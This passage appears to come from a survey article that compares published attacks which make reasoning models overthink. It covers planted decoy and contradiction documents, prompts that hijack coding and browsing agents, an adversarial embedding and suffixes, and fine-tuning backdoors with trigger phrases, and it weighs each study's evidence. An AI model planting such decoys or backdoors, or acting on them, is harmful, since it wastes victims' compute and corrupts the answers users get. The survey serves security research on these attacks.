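Accuracy on the factual questions changed little, apart from a 10-point fall for xAI's Grok on SQuAD. On the murder mysteries, eight of the nine models lost accuracy, and the average fell by 5.6 points. Each model answered only 50 mysteries, so a single model's change could easily be chance, but the number of models that declined suggests that a long digression lowers accuracy somewhat when the question needs careful reasoning.

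A stronger attack can also make the answers worse. Kumar and colleagues tailored the decoy to the document around it and refined it by repeated trials. On FreshQA, this raised DeepSeek-R1's amplification from 5.8 with the generic decoy to 23.3. Its accuracy fell to 80%, from 90% without an attack, and its answers mentioned the decoy more often. GPT-5's amplification reached 27.7 with no loss of accuracy. Tailoring a decoy to each document takes effort, so this attack makes most sense for pages that models will retrieve for many people's questions.

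The attacker can refine decoys on one model and use them against another, though with mixed results. Decoys refined on o1 lengthened DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold, slightly more than decoys refined on DeepSeek-R1 itself. Decoys refined on o1-mini lengthened o1's reasoning only 2.9-fold, compared with 18-fold for decoys refined on o1 itself.

Using a newer model does not protect against these attacks. Under the generic attack, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote about 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025. Kumar and colleagues conclude that models are becoming more vulnerable. The counts show a higher cost per attacked request, but a newer model may also write more without an attack, in which case amplification would rise less than the counts, or not at all.

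### Contradictions and broken problems

A decoy has a solution, so a capable model eventually finishes it. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *CODE*, planted documents that have no solution. Each document sets a rule about how many of its own statements are true, then supplies evidence that cannot satisfy the rule. Each statement looks plausible by itself because it relies on a slightly different way of counting the same thing. The model tries one reading after another, but none removes the conflict.

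The team tested five commercial models on 400 questions with numerical answers that require facts from several sources. For each question, they planted one document in the collection that the system searched, and the search retrieved it every time. An attacker would have to guess the questions in advance to match that retrieval rate. On the 200 questions from HotpotQA, the easier of the two sets, the attack raised DeepSeek-R1's average from 383 reasoning tokens to 7,996, and that of Alibaba's Qwen-Plus from 2,252 to 55,665. Across both sets, amplification ranged from 5.3 times for GPT-5.1 to 24.7 times for Qwen-Plus.

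Zhang and colleagues also report a second set of figures for the same runs, from 12.7 to 43.5. The first set is the average attacked length divided by the average normal length, and the second is the average of each question's ratio. If one question goes from 100 tokens to 4,000 and another from 2,000 to 10,000, the first method gives 14,000 divided by 2,100, or 6.7, while the second averages 40 and 5 to get 22.5. The second method gives every question equal weight, including those that normally need almost no reasoning, where the ratios are highest. The first is closer to the increase in the victim's bill.

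Accuracy rose under this attack for every model on both sets of questions. DeepSeek-R1 went from 50% to 75% on HotpotQA and from 35% to 69% on the harder set. This is probably because the planted document reveals the answer, since the researchers set the number in one of its statements equal to a reference value for the question. The results therefore show that a model can overthink and still answer correctly, but they do not show that overthinking has no effect on accuracy. To test that, the researchers would have to compare the planted document with one that contained the same number but no contradiction.

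When the researchers added the parts of the attack one at a time, the contradiction accounted for most of the extra length. Rewriting the document in a style that invites verification added less in most models. The extra length thus seems to come mainly from a conflict the model cannot settle rather than from wording that suggests caution.

An attacker can also scramble a problem so that it no longer has an answer. *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps the most successful candidates in each round and recombines them. The candidates were mathematics problems with premises removed or borrowed from other problems, or with a question that belonged to a different set of facts. The search used only the models' replies and took about 60 queries per model. The resulting problems generally make no sense, so the attack has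 no correct answer to preserve.

Wang, Cao and colleagues give their best result as a 26.1-fold increase. This compares the longest single reply from DeepSeek-R1 to the scrambled problems with its longest reply to the original ones, on a set of competition problems. The averages on the same set allow a comparison between models:

| Model | Original problems | Scrambled problems | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
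| DeepSeek-R1 | 355 | 8,817 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 3,618 | 13,007 | 3.6 |
| o3 | 416 | 1,618 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,889 | 12,147 | 4.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 looks far more vulnerable than the other models because its ratio is inflated by short replies to the original problems. It wrote only 355 tokens on those, about a tenth of Qwen3-Thinking's average, and its replies to the scrambled problems were still shorter than those of Qwen3-Thinking and Gemini. Since 355 tokens is surprisingly few for a reasoning model on competition mathematics, the other three models give a better idea of what the attack can do.

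In a comparison that bears directly on reflection words, the team found that a search rewarding both long replies and frequent signs of hesitation produced problems that drew longer replies than those found by rewarding length alone. On the competition problems, the best mixture of the two rewards led to an average of 18,315 tokens, compared with 6,258 for length alone. Rewarding hesitation may steer the search towards problems that keep a model re-checking, whereas a long reply can also come from a wordy explanation. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the searches were small, with ten candidates over five rounds, and another mixture did worse than length alone on some of the tests with a second model.

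CatAttack, which Rajeev and colleagues published in 2025, adds an irrelevant sentence, such as a remark about cats, to an otherwise unchanged problem. The attacker looks for sentences that mislead a cheaper model and then uses them against the target. The main result is wrong answers, and Kumar and colleagues report that the added sentence more than triples the odds of one. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that irrelevant details in mathematics problems lowered reasoning models' accuracy by 14.2 to 19.9 percentage points. These errors are a drawback for an attacker who wants to waste computation unnoticed.

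### Subscribers who write the whole prompt

Some attackers are chatbot subscribers who pay a fixed monthly fee, so the provider bears the cost of any unusually long trace. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short puzzles that make other models reason for as long as possible. Each puzzle is the entire request, with no separate user question to answer, and the researchers did not measure accuracy.

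Training such a model by trial and error would normally slow down as the model improved, because better puzzles take the target longer to finish. Liu and colleagues avoided this by estimating the length of the trace from an open model's activations after it read the puzzle but before it wrote anything. Sheng and colleagues had already shown that activations at this point can predict length. Liu's estimates had a correlation of 0.56 with the true lengths on new puzzles, and about the same on a different model. That was enough to tell which of two puzzles would take longer about 71% of the time.

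In tests on ten models, the best version of the attack drew an average of 18,759 tokens per reply. The researchers describe this as six to seven times the length of replies to harmless requests. The ratio depends heavily on which requests they count as harmless:

| Comparison | Average tokens per reply | Increase under attack |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1,158 | 16.2 |
| SimpleBench (trick questions) | 4,267 | 4.4 |
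| Average of the two | 2,713 | 6.9 |
| AIME 2024 problems | 11,926 | 1.6 |
| Puzzles by an ordinary language model | 13,904 | 1.3 |

The last two rows best show how much the method adds. A subscriber who pasted in old competition problems would impose nearly two-thirds of the cost that the trained attacker does, and one who asked an ordinary chatbot for hard puzzles would impose about three-quarters. The trained attacker's puzzles are more varied, however, and a provider could easily recognise a fixed list of competition problems. An automatic screen of prompts and the first part of each reply flagged only 1.6% of the trained attacker's puzzles.

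The same research also uses the word "amplification" for a different quantity, the number of tokens in the reply divided by the number in the prompt:

$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{L_{\text{reasoning}} + L_{\text{answer}}}{L_{\text{prompt}}}$$

The version of the attack with the shortest prompts scored 286.7 on this measure, with about 60 input tokens and 17,096 output tokens. A one-line request for a long essay could also score highly, so the score does not mean that the model reasoned 287 times as long as usual.

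To estimate the effect on other customers, Liu and colleagues simulated a server that handled one request at a time. If a share $m$ of requests are malicious and each takes $c$ times as long as a normal one, the attacker's share of the computing time is

$$\frac{mc}{mc + (1-m)}$$

When 10% of requests were malicious and each reply was limited to 32,000 tokens, the malicious requests took up 64.3% of the server's time, which corresponds to a $c$ of about 16. The number of ordinary requests the server completed per minute fell by half. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, malicious requests took up 27.4% of the time.

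All the ordinary requests in the simulation were short factual questions from SimpleQA. If customers had sent questions like those in SimpleBench, $c$ would be nearer 4.4, assuming that time grows in proportion to tokens, and the attackers' share would be about a third. A service whose customers mostly ask hard questions is less vulnerable to such an attack, because its normal traffic already takes nearly as much processing time.

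*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) needed even less information about the target. It searched for 20-token prompts that made replies as long as possible, using only the length of each reply. It beat four earlier methods on most of the eight models tested. But the team capped replies at 4,096 tokens and reported lengths as a share of that cap, so the results don't show how much longer the replies were than replies to an ordinary request. The experiment also did not measure accuracy.

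ThinkTrap also worked on Llama 3.2, a small Meta model with no reasoning training, so a long reply doesn't necessarily contain long reasoning. On the team's own 16-processor machine, five ThinkTrap requests a minute increased response times up to 100-fold and cut the number of completed requests to as little as 1% of normal. In extreme cases, the service failed completely.

### Agents that write code and use tools

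A coding agent reads many files that other people wrote, and each is a possible place for a decoy. Kumar and colleagues planted decoys in README files, in program code and in skill files, which contain instructions for a particular kind of task. They then asked three agents to write small programs such as games. In their abstract they give the highest amplification for coding agents as 17, and in their introduction as 12.7. Their table of averages supports the lower figure:

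| Agent | Reasoning tokens, normal | Decoy in README | Decoy in code | Decoy in skill file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 186 | 729 (3.9×) | 752 (4.0×) | 795 (4.3×) |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5) | 225 | 319 (1.4×) | 253 (1.1×) | 622 (2.8×) |
| OpenCode (Kimi K2.6) | 722 | 8,716 (12.1×) | 7,269 (10.1×) | 9,175 (12.7×) |

In one run, OpenCode went from 215 reasoning tokens to 9,693 on a blackjack game, 45 times as many, but trace lengths vary too much for a single run to be strong evidence. Every program in the experiment passed its tests, so a developer would still get working code but would pay more for it.

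Decoys in code and README files barely increase Claude Code's reasoning tokens, but a decoy in a README file raised its total output from 2,495 to 6,464 tokens. One in a skill file raised it to 10,545, more than four times the normal figure. Agents sometimes wrote extra programs to solve the decoy instead of working through it in their reasoning. Measuring only the growth in reasoning tokens therefore understates the attack's effect when the model can use tools.

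An agent takes its whole history into account at every step, so text it reads once can lengthen every later step. *OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) exploits this in two stages. First, text in the agent's instructions, or in something it reads, leads it to open a web page that the attacker controls. The page then presents a demanding problem and guidance that affects how the agent reasons afterwards.

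Li and colleagues tested agents that shop online, handle email and operate a computer, using open models such as gpt-oss-120b. The attack increased reasoning tokens up to tenfold and slowed tasks by a similar factor, but the agents still completed nearly as many tasks correctly. The token count includes only reasoning the agent writes out visibly, so it is not directly comparable with figures for hidden traces.

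The attack succeeds only if both stages do. For example, if the agent opened the page in 80% of runs and took up the problem in 75% of those, the attack would succeed in 60% of all runs. The first stage also requires the most from the attacker, because the main version of OTora uses the model's weights to craft the text that leads the agent to the page. The researchers also describe versions that work through an ordinary API.

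Like Kumar and colleagues, the OTora team wanted the agent's work to stay correct. Their additional reason was that a wrong action may trigger an error, a refusal or an early stop, any of which would limit the computation the attacker can waste.

### Why the rankings disagree

OverThink and ReasoningBomb each tested the other's attack and found it much weaker than their own. Kumar and colleagues measured an amplification of 1.12 for ReasoningBomb on o1, compared with 14.6 for OverThink. Liu and colleagues found that replies averaged 7,928 tokens under OverThink and 18,759 under ReasoningBomb.

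Most of the disagreement probably comes from what each test asked the model to do. Kumar and colleagues used FreshQA, where a user asks a factual question and the attacker controls only a document. ReasoningBomb's puzzles were designed to be the whole request. When they appear in a document about something else, the model has no reason to solve them and can just answer the user's question. Liu and colleagues' test, in turn, penalized OverThink for its long prompts, which averaged 1,355 tokens, because it scored attacks partly by reply length per token of prompt. Prompt length matters little to an attacker who plants text on a web page, since the victim's application pays to read it.

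The ranking of the attacks also depends on which models are tested. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the team behind ReasoningBomb, OverThink drew 58 tokens from Kimi-K2, which presumably ignored the decoy, but 31,498 from MiniMax-M2, more than the best version of ReasoningBomb did. On GPT-5, OverThink drew 11,301 tokens and ReasoningBomb drew 6,783, so a ranking based on that model alone would have put OverThink first.

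The baselines differ too. On FreshQA, o1 wrote about 920 reasoning tokens without an attack, whereas ReasoningBomb's six- to sevenfold amplification is measured against an average of 2,713 tokens on two other sets of questions. The comparison by Kumar and colleagues also looks unreliable. They used at most 50 questions for such tests, and every accuracy figure in this comparison is a multiple of 20 percentage points, which would be unlikely with 50 questions and suggests they used far fewer. Their table lists CatAttack's amplification as 1.2, but the token counts beside it, 920 and 1,610, give 1.75.

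The attacks are easier to compare when grouped by what the attacker must control. The figures below are average increases in reasoning or reply tokens, as each team measured them.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Contact with a model | Increase in tokens | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OverThink | A document or file | Queries to the target or a similar model | About 1 to 46 times with a generic decoy | Small on factual questions, average loss of 5.6 points on murder mysteries |
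| CODE | One document per question | Queries to the target | 5.3 to 24.7 times | Rose, probably because the document contained the answer |
| OTora | Text an agent reads, plus a web page | Weights in the main version | Up to 10 times | Almost none |
| CatAttack | A sentence added to the question | Queries to a cheaper model | 1.75 times on o1 | More than triples the odds of a wrong answer |
| Genetic algorithm | The whole problem | About 60 queries | 1.3 to 24.8 times | No correct answer to preserve |
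| ReasoningBomb | The whole prompt | An open model for training | 1.3 to 16 times, depending on the comparison | Not measured |
| ThinkTrap | The whole prompt | Repeated queries to the target | No comparable figure | Not measured |

An attacker who can only edit a web page can use OverThink or CODE, but not ReasoningBomb or ThinkTrap. Those two suit a subscriber who wants to burden a provider and has no need to hide a decoy behind a correct answer. OverThink and CODE were tested on different questions and mostly different models. Both were tested on DeepSeek-R1, though possibly on different versions. It produced about 4,450 reasoning tokens on SQuAD with OverThink's generic decoy, and about 8,000 on HotpotQA with CODE's contradictions. Contradictions may therefore cost a victim more, even though OverThink's headline figure of 46 is almost twice CODE's 24.7.

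## Attacks on reflection words and end markers

A decoy or a contradiction lengthens reasoning indirectly, by giving the model something to work on. Other attacks directly change the probabilities of the control tokens, so that the model writes "Wait" more often and the end marker later on almost any question. These attacks require more access than editing a web page. The four slowdown attacks described here all depend on the model's weights or its training data, and three of them work only if the victim runs a model that the attacker has altered.

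### The Deadlock Attack

Ringel and colleagues trained the embedding of a new token to make continued reasoning more useful. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a trained embedding to make a model reason endlessly. Their Deadlock Attack begins with a single vector, or list of numbers, that they place before the question, where a token's embedding would normally go. At this stage, they leave the rest of the model unchanged.

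They trained the vector on 20 difficult MATH-500 problems, with 100 worked answers to each. At every punctuation mark that ended a step, they measured how likely the model was to write a reflection word next, and adjusted the vector to raise the average:

$$J(e) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S}\ \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W} p(w \mid e, P, a_{\le j})$$

Here $e$ is the vector, $P$ is the problem, $a_{\le j}$ is the worked answer up to position $j$, $S$ is the set of positions with such punctuation, and $W$ is the set of target words, such as "Wait" and "But". With two target words, $J$ is at most 0.5, which it reaches when the model is certain to write one of them after every step.

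The formula does not include the end marker or the length of the trace. It still makes the marker less likely, because a higher probability of "Wait" at the end of a sentence leaves less for the marker. If a sentence averages 20 tokens, a 4,000-token trace has about 200 sentence endings. For 99% of traces to reach that length, the chance of stopping at each ending must be below about one in 20,000.

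The researchers tested the attack on four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters: one from Microsoft's Phi family, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano, and two distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered 143 mathematics questions from GSM8K, the easiest level of MATH-500, and MMLU-Pro. Every attacked run reached the limit of 4,000 tokens. Without the attack, responses averaged 525 to 1,631 tokens, depending on the model and test, and at most 14% reached the limit. The attack therefore made responses about 2.5 to 7.6 times as long on average, but the token limit determined these ratios.

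A second experiment raised the limit to 20,000 tokens for two of the models:

| Test | Phi, normal | Phi, attacked | Phi runs reaching limit | R1-Distill 8B, normal | R1-Distill 8B, attacked | R1-Distill runs reaching limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,098 | 19,357 | 94% | 709 | 20,000 | 100% |
| MATH-500 | 3,620 | 19,899 | 98% | 3,852 | 20,000 | 100% |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 3,252 | 19,936 | 98% | 3,596 | 20,000 | 100% |
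| AIME 2024 | 12,004 | 19,639 | 93% | 12,367 | 20,000 | 100% |

The distilled model's amplification was 28 on GSM8K but only 1.6 on AIME, where it normally writes more than 12,000 tokens. These ratios are approximate because, judging by the percentages, most normal runs covered 500 questions and most attacked runs covered about 50. The Phi model sometimes stopped before 20,000 tokens, so the 100% success rate across all models holds only at the shorter limit.

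The attacked traces contain almost no reasoning. On one GSM8K question, the distilled 8B model began with "But wait, but wait" and repeated the phrase until it reached the limit. The Phi model wrote a few meaningless fragments and then strings of "wait". These outputs resemble the loops that reasoning models can fall into without an attack. The vector seems to start a loop that then sustains itself.

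The model never answers, so the sender can easily see that something is wrong. This matters little because the sender is the attacker, who wants to tie up someone else's server.

### What "one token is enough" means

The Deadlock experiments found no single word that would trap a chatbot when typed into it. The learned vector was not in the model's fixed embedding table, and an ordinary user can send only text, which the software converts token by token into embeddings from that table.

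Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the vector with the embedding of the nearest real token, and the attack stopped working. Its score generally returned to about the level before training. They then tried several ways to make the vector survive the replacement:

- They added random noise during training, so that the vector would still work after small changes. Training succeeded even with noise ten times the usual spread of values in the embedding table, but the replacement still failed.
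- They moved the vector to the nearest real token every 300 training steps and then resumed training. The attack broke each time, and the damage did not shrink with repetition.
- They used other measures of distance, simplified the embeddings before comparing them, and trained ten vectors instead of one. None of these solved the problem.

They also trained two successful vectors separately and tested points on the line between them. Points close to either vector still worked, so small changes to a vector did not stop the attack. The nearest real tokens were too far from the vectors to work.

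The researchers solved this by choosing a rare token as a trigger and overwriting its embedding in the model with the learned vector. The attack then requires someone to download and deploy the altered model, and the attacker to send it a question containing the trigger. The single token works only because its entry in the embedding table was changed, so the attack fails on a model whose weights the attacker hasn't altered.

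The failed replacements also do not prove that ordinary text cannot cause a deadlock. Distance between embeddings only roughly predicts how tokens behave, and the researchers did not test every token in the vocabulary or search directly for a harmful combination.

They also describe the attack as possible with as little as one training example, but in their own tests, a vector trained on a single problem scored well on that problem and worked poorly on new questions. The reliable version used 20 problems.

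### Requests for brevity and an empty trace

Zhang and colleagues tested whether three existing methods for shortening reasoning could stop Deadlock on GSM8K. Two ask the model to reason briefly, and the third, NoThinking, fills in and closes the trace before the model starts. With each method, every triggered run on all four models still reached the 4,000-token limit.

The failure of the prompts is unsurprising, since a model stuck repeating two words is no longer following instructions. NoThinking closes the reasoning trace in advance, so when it fails, the repetition must be happening in the space meant for the answer. An operator who inserts the end marker at a token limit might therefore get a loop there too, although the researchers did not test this. They also did not try banning the reflection words, which would counteract the change the vector was trained to make.

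Their table of these results has a column for average tokens, but its entries are between 96 and 131, and the first row repeats the earlier running times in seconds. So only the success rates are usable.

### Does the backdoor harm normal use?

Zhang and colleagues report that the altered models perform almost as well as the originals when the trigger is absent, but their first test seems to weaken that claim. The Phi model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro mathematics fell from 86% to 76%, and the distilled 8B model's accuracy on easy MATH-500 problems fell from 93.0% to 83.7%. Of the other ten scores, six fell by two to eight points and four rose by about two.

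The MMLU-Pro test had 50 questions, so the ten-point fall represents five answers. For a score near 80%, the standard error on a test this size is almost six points, and the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about eight. The fall could easily be due to chance, but a test this small could also miss a real loss of several points.

A larger test in the appendix ran two of the four models on 500 samples from each of six datasets, covering mathematics, programming, health and common sense. Nine of the twelve scores rose and three fell, none by more than 2.6 points. The Phi model's score rose from 81.6% to 84.0% on the dataset where it had earlier lost ten points.

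The backdoor's design is a better argument than either test. If the trigger token never appears, the model never reads the altered embedding, so its computations don't change. The score changes would then come only from random sampling. This is exactly true only if the model uses separate tables to read tokens and compute logits. If one table does both, overwriting the entry also changes the trigger token's logit at every position, which could have small effects elsewhere.

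### A suffix made of ordinary tokens

Si, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, searched among real tokens from the start, so they didn't have to convert a vector into text. Their attack adds ten tokens to the end of a question. They ran a separate search for each question, using the model's gradients to decide which replacements to try. The attacker therefore needs a model's weights to find the suffix, but can then send it to an unaltered model as ordinary text.

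The search rewarded three things. The first was a higher probability for a long answer that the model had written earlier under a prompt designed to draw out detail. The researchers gave weight only to the 1% of tokens in that answer that depended most on the prompt, because the model could predict the others anyway. The second was words that often opened sentences in the model's long answers, including "Wait", "Alternatively", "Maybe" and "Hmm". The third was a lower probability for both the end marker and the token that ends the whole response.

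They tested 50 questions from each of two sets of school mathematics, using two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. With greedy decoding, the results were:

| Model | Test | Reasoning tokens | Whole response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based, 8B | GSM8K | 574 → 1,914 | 839 → 2,074 | 70% → 92% |
| Llama-based, 8B | ORCA | 344 → 1,575 | 603 → 1,743 | 82% → 80% |
| Qwen-based, 7B | GSM8K | 169 → 1,531 | 479 → 1,724 | 82% → 88% |
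| Qwen-based, 7B | ORCA | 379 → 1,459 | 626 → 1,624 | 86% → 88% |

Reasoning became 3 to 9 times as long. The ninefold increase started from a trace of only 169 tokens, and the whole response in that case became 3.6 times as long. Random suffixes of the same length had little effect on GSM8K.

The Llama-based model solved 11 more GSM8K problems with the suffix than without it. This model had been stopping too soon, and at least some of the reasoning added by the attack was useful. A victim would still pay for the extra reasoning but would have little reason to suspect an attack.

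Si and colleagues also tested which part of the search mattered. The figures are average reasoning tokens for the Llama-based model on GSM8K:

| What the search rewarded | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 574 | 476 |
| Long answer only | 1,100 | 1,104 |
| Long answer and reflection words | 1,169 | 1,095 |
| Long answer and later end markers | 1,447 | 1,184 |
| All three | 1,914 | 1,437 |

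Rewarding reflection words alone made almost no difference, while suppressing the end markers alone helped more. Doing both had a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects, probably because a "Wait" lengthens a trace only if the model does not stop soon afterwards, and suppressing the end markers makes stopping less likely. The comparison covers one model and 50 questions, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

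The suffixes had uneven effects on models they were not made for. Those made for the Qwen-based model raised o1-mini's average reasoning length from about 205 tokens to 591, and o3-mini's from 247 to 645. The same suffixes lengthened the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 by about a fifth and that of QwQ-32B by nearly a third. Suffixes made for the Llama-based model slightly shortened the reasoning of both DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Si and colleagues suggest that a suffix transfers best between models that split text into the same tokens. But this does not explain why the OpenAI models, which split text differently, had the largest relative increases.

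### BadThink and its comparison with OverThink

An attacker can also teach a model to reason at length by tampering with its training data. In *BadThink*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker controls part of a model's fine-tuning data. Each poisoned example adds an unusual phrase to the question and a long, fluent passage before the original reasoning, but keeps the answer correct. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote these passages and improved them over several rounds, using scores for fluency and similarity to real reasoning traces.

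The passage discusses how one might approach a problem without starting to solve it. After fine-tuning, the trigger phrase makes the model write a similar preamble before it solves the problem. BadThink works because a fine-tuned model continues a trace the way its training examples did, so the attack does not depend on reflection words.

The researchers fine-tuned six models with 500 examples, 30% of them poisoned. With the trigger, reasoning traces became 7 to 18 times as long on MATH-500 and 30 to 64 times as long on GSM8K. Two of the models also produced much longer traces when only 50 of the examples (10%) were poisoned.

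The claim that answers stay the same is less well supported. With the longer of two passage lengths, triggering changed accuracy on GSM8K by 82 percentage points in the smallest model and by 86 in one of the 7B models. These changes would be gains under the researchers' formula, but they are almost certainly losses, because models that normally solve most GSM8K problems could not plausibly improve that much. Accuracy in the 14B and 32B models changed by less than eight points on either test.

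Each of these results comes from only 15 questions, and Liu and colleagues removed outliers and broken traces before calculating them. These exclusions could make the attack look more reliable than it is, because such an attack can fail by breaking the trace.

The researchers compared BadThink with OverThink, the attack that plants decoy problems, on a 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. BadThink made the reasoning trace more than twice the normal median length in 94% of runs, while OverThink did so in 20%. Nearly all of OverThink's traces stayed under 3,000 tokens, while BadThink's often passed 10,000.

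The comparison shows that a backdoor is more reliable on a model the attacker has trained to respond to it, but not that BadThink is the greater threat. OverThink works on unaltered models, and Kumar and colleagues designed it for questions about retrieved documents, whereas this test attached a decoy to a mathematics problem. A small distilled model may also be more likely to ignore a decoy than the commercial models in the original tests.

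Liu and colleagues tested whether the padded reasoning looked unusual by training a classifier on six features of style, such as sentence length and punctuation. It distinguished BadThink's traces from normal ones with 67% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. For a simpler backdoor that taught the model to repeat its reasoning, accuracy was 89%. But the features did not include the total length of the trace, which would be the most obvious sign of an attack that multiplies it by ten or more.

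### BadReasoner and adjustable length

In *BadReasoner* (Yi, Fei and colleagues, 2025), the model reasons for longer when the attacker repeats the trigger more often. To create training examples, the researchers had a stronger model add one or two re-checks to a correct trace, one for each trigger in the question. The re-checks began with phrases such as "Let's double-check".

They fine-tuned five models on 300 examples: 100 normal ones, 100 with one trigger and 100 with two. The table gives the average response length and the accuracy on 100 questions per test:

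| Model | Test | No trigger | One trigger | Two triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 7B | GSM8K | 135 tokens, 66% | 315 tokens, 76% | 458 tokens, 80% |
| R1-Distill 7B | MATH-500 | 254 tokens, 45% | 704 tokens, 61% | 859 tokens, 64% |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 162 tokens, 87% | 313 tokens, 87% | 424 tokens, 88% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 269 tokens, 49% | 759 tokens, 78% | 891 tokens, 78% |

Across all five models, the trigger made responses about 2 to 5 times as long. Another version was trained with one, two and three triggers. Using four triggers lengthened responses further, so the models had learned something more general than three fixed responses. On the 7B model, 20 examples for each number of triggers were enough to make two triggers produce more text than one.

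The baselines in this experiment were unusually short. In Si and colleagues' tests, an ordinary QwQ-32B wrote about 1,900 reasoning tokens on GSM8K questions, while the version here wrote 162 without a trigger and 424 with two. Even under attack, it used less than a quarter of the ordinary model's tokens, so the attack would be unlikely to exhaust a server.

The fine-tuning data probably caused this, since most of its traces were shorter than 500 tokens. It also seems to have made the models much worse at mathematics. QwQ-32B scored 47% on MATH-500 after fine-tuning on clean examples alone, although the original model averaged over 90% in Liu, Shen and colleagues' tests, which included the harder AIME. The trigger may therefore have greatly improved accuracy on MATH-500 by partly restoring reasoning that the fine-tuning had removed. The experiment shows that an attacker can teach a model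 to add re-checks on demand, but not that this would make a model that already reasons at length much more expensive to run.

The backdoor survived two attempts to counter it. When Yi and colleagues told the models to answer as concisely as possible, one trigger still roughly doubled the length. After they fine-tuned the altered models again on 100 clean examples, additional triggers still produced longer reasoning.

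### Backdoors that remove reasoning

Breaking of Thought, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, has the opposite aim. Yi and colleagues describe it as a backdoor that makes a model answer without reasoning when the trigger appears, which lowers the model's performance.

The damage probably depends on how hard the question is. In Yang, Wang and colleagues' tests, an unaltered Qwen3-8B given an empty trace lost far more accuracy on AIME than on the easier MATH-500. If Breaking of Thought has a similar effect, it would be hard to notice on easy questions. It would also reduce token use and save the operator money, so monitoring for unusually high token use would not reveal the attack.

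### Empty answers from DeepSeek-R1

*Process or Result?* (Cui, Hooi and colleagues, 2025) reports that some prompts could make an unaltered DeepSeek-R1 produce reasoning and then return an empty answer. The researchers came across this fault, which they called "thinking stopped", while giving the model earlier reasoning traces in which they had changed a few digits.

*Token-Efficient Prompt Injection Attack* (Cui, Cai and Wang, 2025) showed that a model's own reasoning about a simple calculation could cause the fault when someone supplied that reasoning as a new prompt. Shortened traces of subtraction caused the fault in 65% of attempts. Traces of multiplication are longer and contain more steps, but after the same shortening they caused it in only 33%.

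They attributed it to an end marker that came too early. In their account, the supplied reasoning leads the model to treat its reasoning as finished, so it immediately writes the end marker and then the answer. The server wrongly classifies that answer as reasoning and has nothing left to return as the answer. They based this explanation on a related test in which they placed the supplied reasoning at the start of the model's own output. The model then often wrote an end marker followed by a normal answer.

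Cui and Zuo (2025), in *Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models*, concluded the reverse, that the end marker never appears. Three observations support this:

- When they deliberately caused an early end marker, the reasoning stopped in its usual place and carried on in the answer. An early marker thus produced a misplaced answer rather than an empty one.
- Setting a very low limit on the length of the final answer hardly changed the amount of reasoning during the fault. If the supposed reasoning had really been the answer, the limit should have shortened it.
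- They took the reasoning from a failed response and asked the model to continue. It wrote nothing more. When they added the end marker to the same text, the model produced a normal answer.

The last observation is the best evidence, because adding only the missing marker repaired the response. It suggests that the model ended its output without closing the trace, so the server classified everything as reasoning. The earlier test does not contradict this, because Cui, Cai and Wang placed a nearly finished trace at the start of the model's output, which made the end marker the normal next step.

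The second explanation also fits another of their results. The fault usually disappeared if they started the model's output with a single space, perhaps because this began the answer for the model. Neither explanation is certain. Both teams worked through an interface that hid how the server separated reasoning from answers, and Cui and Zuo give examples of their three observations but don't count how often each occurred.

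Cui and Zuo then used the early marker in an attack of their own. Their inserted text was 109 tokens long, while the earlier method averaged more than 2,000. It led the model to write the end marker almost immediately, and included a vague, difficult question to keep the model reasoning. The unfinished reasoning then filled the space meant for the answer. Under the conditions that most favored the attack, 96% of responses lacked the correct answer to the user's question. The attack worked better when the limit on answer length was low.

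This attack ends the trace, but the model keeps reasoning afterward. Koh, Choi and colleagues saw something similar after inserting end markers into QwQ-32B's traces, though rarely with Qwen3-14B. In both the attack and the QwQ-32B traces, the marker affected where the software displayed the text more than it affected what the model did next.

All these tests of the fault used DeepSeek-R1 as providers served it in 2025, so they do not show whether current models have the same weakness. Even then, the marker that worked on DeepSeek's own service did not work on two other providers' services. Providers could fix some of these problems by changing their server software, but others might require retraining the model.

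### Wrong results that override correct steps

The digit changes made by Cui, Hooi and colleagues had another effect, even when the model did answer. The researchers altered the results at the ends of calculations and left the earlier steps intact. These "ending tokens" are ordinary digits, unrelated to the marker that closes a trace.

For example, DeepSeek-R1 correctly multiplied 38,697,082 by 4,133,991 to get 159,973,388,714,262. The researchers changed one digit of the product in its reasoning, then asked the same question again and included the altered reasoning as the model's "previous thought". The model adopted the wrong product, even though its new response contained correct steps.

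They tested five models on word problems with large numbers, counting only problems that a model could solve without interference. Their scoring scale runs from 0.5 when a model ignores a changed digit to 1 when it adopts it. Converted to percentages, the share of cases in which each model adopted the wrong digit was approximately:

| Model | No warning | Told there may be errors | Told there are errors | Answer begun with a correction |
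|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 67% | 67% | 0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Kimi k1.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| Doubao | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not tested |

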